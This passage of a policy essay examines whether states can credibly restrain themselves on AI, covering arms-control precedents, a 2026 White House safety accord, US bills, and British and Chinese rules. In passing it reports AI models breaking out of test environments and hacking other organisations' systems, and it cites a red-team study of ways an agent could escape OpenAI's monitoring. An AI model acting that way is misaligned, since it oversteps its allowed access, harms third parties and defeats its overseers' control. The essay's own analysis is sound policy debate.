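- **Automatic degradation.** A first strike would trigger the locking or destruction of the attacker's own key assets, such as military data centres. The closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which a complaint by one participant could bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. For data centres or weapons, a false alarm could be disastrous.

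Patell and Guest say that the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today and that it is far from obvious that it should.

### Why doubt can make reassurance easier

In the model so far, A is certain to get a decisive advantage. A real rival can doubt whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on track to get it, and whether the country would use it to dominate others. If B puts these chances at 50, 40 and 60 per cent, the combined risk is their product, 12 per cent, just above the 10 per cent that B tolerates.

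If the United States can bring the last figure below 50 per cent, B waits. If B were sure that the advantage was possible and coming, the United States would have to bring that figure down to 10 per cent. Modest measures that are enough when B is uncertain can therefore be far too weak when B is sure. If B expects to catch up, the promise only has to last until then.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of essays on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats humans across a broad range of tasks. In it, James Fearon, whose theory of tied hands and sunk costs Patell and Guest adapt, argues that AGI is unlikely to make a disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear state reliable. The target could use decoys and submarines or smuggle bombs in, and the attacker could never rehearse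 the whole operation. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true, and therefore advises a government that is ahead not to oversell the technology.

Sarah Kreps, however, thinks the long period of ambiguity before AGI is the most dangerous part, because states may misjudge what their rivals can do. This is compatible with Patell and Guest's argument, since doubt reassures a rival that would otherwise expect certain defeat but alarms one that had assumed it was safe.

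Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reject the premise that a state can earn this kind of trust, and prefer deterrence through threats to sabotage dangerous AI projects. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their article in AI Frontiers, also raises a problem that a state's promises about its intentions cannot solve. If a state lets AI systems design their successors with little human oversight, even its allies have reason to fear that it will lose control of the AI.

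In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that threats of sabotage would work, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and there is no obvious moment to strike. Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but admits that such promises would be too weak on their own.

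### Sincere promises that a rival cannot rely on

A rival can be right to disbelieve a government's sincere promise, because a later government may break it or the present one may want something different once it is stronger. A state's failure to bind itself is therefore no proof of ethics-washing or safety-washing. A credible promise does not prove sincerity either. In the model, a penalty above 100 makes an aggressive government's promise credible even though that government would break it if it could.

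Whether a charge of washing is fair depends partly on how binding the government said its promise was. "We do not intend to use AI to threaten other countries" may be an honest report of current policy. But if a minister says the country has guaranteed that it will not do this, and the next minister could reverse the policy by memo, the claim is false.

A government that expects to keep its commitments may still refuse a huge penalty for breaking them, because it may fear that somebody will wrongly accuse it of a breach. Brundage accepts that convincing others may require a state to give up flexibility that it cannot spare. A promise that no successor can break also raises a democratic objection, because voters who elect a new government usually expect it to be able to change course.

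### What the missile treaty achieved

The opposing view is that states bind themselves all the time, through constitutions, treaties, inspections and courts. Goldsmith and Levinson (2009) point out in *Law for States* that constitutional law has the same weakness that makes people sceptical of international law, since no authority can force powerful political actors to obey it. Yet most people assume that constitutions restrain governments. Goldsmith and Levinson quote the question "why do people with guns obey people without guns?" and treat it as a real puzzle. Their comparison shows that a promise can matter without an enforcer above the state, but it does not prove that treaties work, because one could also conclude that constitutions are weaker than they look.

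The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, is a good test. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846 (NATO, 2019). It was also the first agreement under which the superpowers used extensive on-site inspections (Arms Control Association, *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*). The treaty does well on most of the five questions because it bound the armed forces themselves, required a large and visible change, and let each side check the other's compliance.

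The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty lasted through several changes of government, including the collapse of the Soviet Union. American officials first raised concerns about a new Russian missile in May 2013, 25 years after the treaty took effect. Russia denied breaking the treaty and kept the missile.

The INF Treaty was weakest on the fourth question, what a state would lose by breaching or leaving it. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019 and left six months later. Bugos (2019), in *U.S. Completes INF Treaty Withdrawal*, reports that the Pentagon tested a type of missile the treaty had banned on 18 August, 16 days after the exit. The Chinese government said the real US aim was "military and strategic edge". NATO blamed Russia alone, but the White House had also cited the missiles held by China, which had never joined the treaty.

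Even so, the treaty had constrained the United States. The defence secretary, Mark Esper, said the new missile programmes were in their early stages because the country had "scrupulously complied", according to the U.S. Department of Defense. Esper had an interest in saying so, but the state of the programmes supports his claim. Destroying the missiles had worked like a temporary foreclosure guarantee, since a government that wanted them back had to develop them again. That is roughly the kind of delay that might satisfy a rival who needs only enough time to catch up.

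AI gives states fewer ways to bind themselves that others can verify. An inspector can watch a missile being cut up, but deleting a model proves little if a copy exists elsewhere. Brundage is more hopeful, partly because inspectors already visit chemical factories without revealing the factories' commercial secrets.

Arms control itself has since weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. In August, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that the two countries had gone half a year without arms control. Russia had offered to keep the limits, and Washington had declined.

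### Whether leading is the safest course

Governments that will not bind themselves sometimes argue that the world is safer if they lead. President Trump said of the withdrawal from the INF Treaty that if Russia would not keep its commitments, "we always have to be in the lead". Applied to AI, the argument is that somebody will build the most powerful systems anyway, and a careful state with a lead has time to make them safe. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the United States is now publicly committed to winning the race.

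This can be a sincere belief, and serious analysts hold versions of it. Kreps thinks that reaching AGI sooner, and more openly, could shorten the dangerous period of guessing. Mazarr thinks the United States must avoid falling decisively behind, because a state that expects to lose may do something desperate. His argument supports keeping up, but not seeking the largest possible lead. Brundage fears that competition leads to cut corners on safety, and he answers the case for speed by arguing that the resulting damage grows as AI improves. Mueller thinks racing hard may make a rival more difficult to reassure, though restraint might not impress the rival much either.

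A government that uses safety as an excuse for racing can justify racing whatever the facts are, because the country always has to either catch up or stay ahead. A government that wants a lead in order to buy time for safety should be able to say how large a lead is enough and what it will do with the time. If the lead grows and the time spent on safety does not, buying time for safety was probably not the reason for the policy.

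Observers can also judge a government's sincerity by how it responds to an offer of mutual limits, since fear of a rival is a poor reason to refuse a halt that both sides can check. Refusal is strong evidence of insincerity only if the checks would work, and many of the checks needed for AI do not exist yet. Until they do, sincere and opportunistic governments may both refuse.

Measures that do not slow AI development are a better test of sincerity. Telling more members of Congress about covert action, for example, does not slow the training of a model. A sincere believer might still refuse one such measure for another reason, such as secrecy, but would have little reason to refuse them all.

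What a government says to foreign audiences is weaker evidence. A government that took the danger of a preventive attack seriously would avoid boasting that AI will bring it military dominance. But Mueller notes that companies and individuals seeking investment influence expectations of that dominance more than the American government does, so a rival may hear such boasts even if no official has made them.

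Mixed motives make this harder. An official can sincerely believe that leading in AI is safest and also find the belief convenient because it spares their own department any limits. A government could help outsiders judge its sincerity by publishing, before it has a large lead, the conditions under which it would slow down. A foreign rival would still worry that a later government might rewrite those conditions, but voters and legislators could hold the government that published them to its own standard.

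## Voluntary accords and binding proposals in autumn 2026

The American government's most prominent AI safety promise of 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, relied on companies to keep it. President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed it on 29 September, after what *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) called the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached beyond their test environments, in several cases into other organisations' systems.

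"Super intelligence" here is the president's new name for AI, whereas "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any person. On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to use the new name in place of "artificial intelligence", Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The document that Trump posted online has one page of commitments and one of signatures. Its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*.

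### What the companies promised

The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most capable models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways".
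2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and makes sure that fixes happen.

The first of the five questions is who is bound. Trump compared the accord to a constitution and added, "I signed it as president", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. But a constitution limits a government, and all four layers here are duties of companies. The president's signature works more like the Australian government's endorsement of "carbon neutral" gas firms, since it lends official approval to what companies claim about themselves. Australia required firms to buy offsets before it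 endorsed them, whereas Trump praised the American companies on the day they signed, telling reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing".

All six signatories of 2026 had made similar voluntary promises before. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), companies promised the Biden administration internal and external red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. Nvidia signed that version, and Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a similar one two months earlier. xAI was on neither list, but it joined the voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024.

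The accord goes beyond red-teaming, which tests whether someone can trick a model into explaining how to make a poison. Its audits of controls check whether the company would notice and respond, which is closer to what went wrong in 2026. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A team with real authority might have prevented that. The accord asks companies to "empower" such a team but leaves open whether it can stop a training run or delay a launch. A team that can only write reports would fail the same test as Google's nine-day council, because the rest of the company could carry on without it.

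On the third question, about outside checks, the accord is weaker than the term "independent external auditor" suggests. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and neither the government nor the public has a right to see the findings. Accountants also work for the companies they audit, but a company listed on an American stock exchange has to publish its auditor's opinion. Trump defended self-policing by saying "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", yet the accord's third layer depends on somebody doing that. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that developers can work under constraints that outsiders verify and audit independently. If they are right, the accord could have asked for public reports.

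### What "morally binding" means

The phrase "morally binding" comes from Trump's remarks to reporters after the meeting, and CBS News used it in the headline *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and promised to name an overseer for the agreement within days, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Neither the committee nor the overseer is among the four layers, and an overseer without legal powers could do little to a company that ignored a request. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism.

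The four commitments carry no penalties. They also have no deadlines, so nobody could say whether a company that hires its auditor in 2028 has met its commitment.

Companies that break the accord may still face consequences. The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, and has done so when firms broke their own published privacy promises. A company that advertised an independent audit it never had would run the same risk. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, and Duball noticed that he left out the Commission.

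Companies can also face lawsuits when their models do damage. OpenAI already faces a class action in California over a break-in at Hugging Face. The plaintiffs rely on a state computer fraud law that would have applied without any accord. The law makes harm expensive, but a signatory that quietly dropped its auditor would pay nothing under it until a model hurt someone.

None of the four layers concerns the armed forces or the intelligence services, which answers the fifth question. The word "unintended" matters here too, because an intelligence agency that used a model to break into a foreign ministry's network would be using it as intended.

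### Congress in the same week

In the same week, a Republican objection blocked a bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, that would have made safety reviews mandatory. The Senate can pass a bill without a roll-call vote if no senator objects, so one objection does not show that most senators opposed mandatory reviews. Two of Warner's other bills, on health-care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that Warner would keep trying.

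House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the White House meeting, pledged "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

Metzinger's narrower definition of ethics-washing, as a way to delay or replace regulation, could apply here, because Congress had a bill before it. But the accord did not cause the deadlock. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* early on 29 September, hours before the signing, that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections. At most, the accord could have made a stalled effort easier to abandon. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for legislation that Trump continues to oppose.

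The administration also had a second voluntary arrangement, a confidential federal framework for reviewing the most capable models, which resulted from an executive order of 2 June. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework, and objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to such systems. The framework might constrain companies more than the accord does, since government testers would see the models themselves, but outsiders can't tell while the terms are secret. As with military reviews, there is a good reason to hide a model's weaknesses but hardly any to hide the rules of the process.

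### What the signatories did next

Some signatories soon went beyond the terms of the accord. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay is costly in a competitive industry, but its effect on the whole field is probably small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. The accord does not require companies to slow down, so the delay is better evidence about Anthropic than about the White House.

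On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. OpenAI is free to drop the proposal.

The best evidence that outside evaluation can work comes from an exercise that began before the accord. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), the evaluation group METR reported several ways an AI agent could have escaped the monitoring OpenAI had in place on 21 July. When the testing began, OpenAI did not monitor its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. METR had deep access and published its findings, neither of which the accord requires.

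On 9 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information, which they dispute. One of them, Tomek Korbak, told the Associated Press that the complaint was about how Korbak communicated with METR, which Korbak regarded as part of the job. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, but it points to a gap in the third layer, because external auditors depend on employees speaking frankly and the accord does not protect employees who do.

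### The case for a voluntary accord

Defenders of voluntary agreements have reasons that do not depend on trusting the companies. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard of self-regulation, but warns that it leaves other questions open.

The most obvious advantage of a voluntary accord is speed. Senators had been unable to agree on a text, and laws take time to come into force even after they pass, as the delays to the EU's high-risk rules show. Six companies could agree in an afternoon to hire auditors. But this speed helps only if the companies then act quickly, and an accord without dates gives them no particular reason to.

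Flexibility is a stronger argument for the accord. Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House report on AI. A detailed statute could become outdated in the same way. But a legislature can write a lasting requirement into law, such as an independent auditor, and let a regulator update the details. Under the accord, the companies will update the details themselves in regular meetings to set standards and best practices. They know the technology better than any regulator does, but they also share an interest in a standard that none of them will fail.

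The third argument is that the accord is a step towards law. The text supports this a little: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* took this to mean that Washington was considering giving the agreement legal force, but the sentence doesn't go that far. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start, whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu read as a declaration that the job was done.

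The companies that signed voluntary commitments in 2023 intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. This was a clearer link to law than anything in the new accord. Three years later there were no such federal regulations, and another president was collecting signatures for similar promises. Defenders could answer that no law followed because the 2024 election changed the government. That may be true, but a voluntary accord is a weak step towards law if the next election can undo it.

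The accord still does better than most of the summit declarations on Floridi's signs of soft law that leads to binding law. It gives specific duties to identifiable actors and includes some monitoring, though only inside each company. It has no review date or timetable for legislation. Audits could also help a later law less directly, by creating a profession of people who can check an AI developer's controls and whom a regulator could hire.

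### Three American bills

By early December members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most capable models, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Companies that signed the accord could leave it by issuing a press release, but if one of these proposals became law, they would have to persuade Congress to change it.

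The three differ in how much they would demand. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer would know that the regulator could block a model but would not know in advance exactly what the model had to satisfy. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. A regulator that can only block models has to notice a danger and act in time. Under an approval rule, a slow or understaffed regulator delays the company instead of letting a bad model through. Companies will dislike the MONITOR Act because of these delays.

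The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would intervene most in how the companies operate. It would place government evaluators inside them and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a critic of the White House accord, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. The draft includes measures on all three, though most of its provisions would start only after 18 months.

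All three proposals cover what developers build and release. As Transformer describes them, their main provisions do not limit what the Pentagon or an intelligence agency does with a model it has obtained. They could affect the government indirectly, because private companies make most of the strongest American systems. If a regulator blocked a model, federal agencies might lose it too, unless the final text let them use models that the public could not. Whether the bills would limit the state may therefore depend mainly on whether they include that exception.

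The choice of regulator matters for the same reason. The Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business, and its secretary was able to rename the American safety institute in 2025 without asking Congress. A statute would make the new regulator harder to abolish, but a president who wanted to win an AI race could still appoint a department head who approved everything. Government evaluators inside a company would be a real check on the company, but they would do little to restrain the government that employed them.

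### Britain's global code and its supposed ban

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham now plans a global code for AI. The code is still only a plan and binds nobody. Even if adopted, it would be soft law unless states made it binding.

Britain gives up little by proposing a global code, which would mainly constrain other countries' industries because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. It also needs the agreement of governments that may refuse. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) advertised the American delegation's "rejection of global governance". The British government could make its offer more credible by passing the code's rules into its own law first and applying them to its own ministries.

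The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, November 2026) suggests the language that states can easily accept. It opens with a "common responsibility" for building safe AI, and its signatories hold, correctly, that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. But a duty that everybody shares is difficult to enforce against anyone. The White House accord was clearer on this point: "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

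Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, has made a much stronger claim, that superintelligence is effectively banned already. Unlike a plan, this can be checked against current law. A legal ban would specify which act is forbidden, to whom, and with what penalty. British law punishes people who break into computers and makes businesses liable for some kinds of harm. These laws apply to what someone does with a system, regardless of how capable it is, and they do not stop anyone from training it. The country's safety institute has no legal power to stop a model either.

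The minister's best argument probably rests on the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Section 3 obliges employers to run their business, so far as is reasonably practicable, without exposing the public to risks to health or safety. Inspectors can also issue notices prohibiting activities that risk serious injury. If a developer could not control a superintelligent system, training it might breach the Section 3 duty. But this would be a novel use of a law written for factories and building sites. An inspector would have to recognise the danger in time, and a judge would have to agree that software posed it. The developer could also train the model abroad. "Effectively banned" is therefore an overstatement. At most, existing law might be used to stop the training.

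The 1974 Act also shows how states can exempt themselves from enforcement. Its general duties bind the Crown, which includes government departments, but its sections on notices and prosecution do not. If the Ministry of Defence trained a dangerous system, it could breach the Act, but an inspector could not prosecute it. Even on the most generous reading of the minister's claim, the ban could be enforced only when a company breaks it.

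### China's rules for companies

China is the clearest example of a state with demanding rules for AI companies and few for itself. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment. Providers must also exclude a list of forbidden content, including incitement to subvert state power. A company that does not comply can lose its permission to operate. Judged by whether the bound party has to act differently, the measures are much stricter than the White House accord.

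Article 2 of the Measures exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Research laboratories, the police and the army can all rely on this exemption. The Measures mostly concern what citizens can read, so applying them to a tool that no citizen sees would make little sense. But because of the exemption, their strictness is not evidence of how the state uses AI in secret.

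China's privacy statute, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, covers state bodies. But when one breaks the law, Article 68 leaves it to another part of the state, either a superior body or the departments responsible for data protection, to order a correction. That may work well for a careless local hospital, but it is unlikely to work when the superior body ordered the surveillance.

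In the most recent measure, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who reach a model through a website or an app. Exporters already have to register in advance until the ministry adopts a final list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

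The ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims, but the details of the controls only partly fit that safety claim. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. A model that anyone can download is easier to misuse than one whose owner can cut off a customer, so a government concerned only with misuse would worry most about open models. The exemption has a practical reason, since no licence can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Even so, the controls fit the aim of keeping valuable technology from rivals at least as well as the aim of keeping dangerous technology from criminals. This is weak evidence of safety-washing, because the ministry never claimed that misuse was its only concern. The evidence would be stronger if officials cited the controls to foreign audiences as proof of restraint, because the controls limit who else can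 have the technology and leave the Chinese state free to use it.

### The answers side by side

The table puts the five questions to each measure, as matters stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Who is bound | What must change | Who outside can check and enforce | Cost of breach or exit | Defence and intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies, by a moral promise | Controls, a checking team, an auditor, a board committee | An auditor who reports to the company's board | Reputation; perhaps a deception case | No duties |
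| British global code (planned) | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | None yet | No duties yet |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers | Face evaluation, without binding safety standards | Commerce Department regulator | A blocked model | No clear limit on agencies |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Developers | Get approval before release | Commerce Department regulator | A blocked release | No clear limit on agencies |
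| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developers | Admit evaluators, accept liability, perhaps slow down | Commerce Department regulator and courts | A blocked model; damages | No clear limit on agencies |
| Chinese rules for generative AI | Companies that serve the public | Pass a security assessment, control content | Internet regulator | Loss of permission to operate | Outside the rules |
| Chinese export controls (draft) | Exporters | Register now, seek licences later | Commerce ministry | Penalties for illegal export | State issues the licences |

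The American bills and the Chinese rules look strongest in the fourth column, where "outside" means outside the company. No row includes an independent checker that could tell a foreign government whether Washington or Beijing would restrain itself. No government in the table gives up anything of its own that it could not take back.

### When a government says it is racing

A government can be accused of washing only if its conduct contradicts its claims, and the American government has been quite open about its aims. In September 2025 the White House titled its account of a dinner for technology executives *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance* (White House, 2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that in December Trump described the administration's policies as "committed to total dominance in technology right now" and said that America wanted to "stay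 number one by a lot". In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), the president's science adviser recalled approvingly that Vice President Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported in June that nearly three dozen countries had signed a text committing them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains. It is also soft law, so a signatory could pass a strict AI statute next year without breaking any legal duty. But a government that signed it and then took credit for a declaration on AI safety would be open to the charge of safety-washing, since it would be promising different things to different audiences.

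It would be wrong to accuse a government of pretending to hold back when it announces that it intends to win the AI race. Critics who think the race is dangerous can make the simpler complaint that the policy is reckless. Calling it "washing" can even weaken their complaint, because the term implies that the government's fault is dishonesty and that more candour would fix it.

This covers only claims of restraint, though, and the accord claims safety. A government can race openly and still tell people that the race is safe. Rugaber and colleagues reported that the White House meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about the technology, and the message was that the companies had taken charge of the problem. Amodei spoke of both winning the race and winning "safely". The claim of safety can be false even if the claim to be racing is true, and outsiders could test it by finding out whether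 the auditors exist, what they found and whether the companies acted on it. If the companies carry out the four layers properly, the accord will have been an honest if limited measure. If no auditor ever reports a serious problem while models go on breaking into other people's systems, the government will have vouched for a false reassurance.

### Strict for companies, free for the state

Governments that regulate companies present the opposite difficulty. If critics point to the absence of limits on the state, defenders can cite existing fines, licences and security assessments. China's rules for chatbots are strict, and the MONITOR Act would be too. Defenders may even argue that regulating companies proves good faith, since the government sacrifices some economic growth.

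That argument has some force in a country where companies build the best systems and the state has to buy from them. Limits on developers then limit what the state can buy, since an army can't deploy a model that nobody was allowed to train. The argument has much less force if the state has its own laboratories, can order a company to work for it in secret, or exempts its own purchases. Rules for companies can even strengthen the state's position. A government that decides which models reach the public, and has priority access to those that don't, may end up with better AI than anyone it governs.
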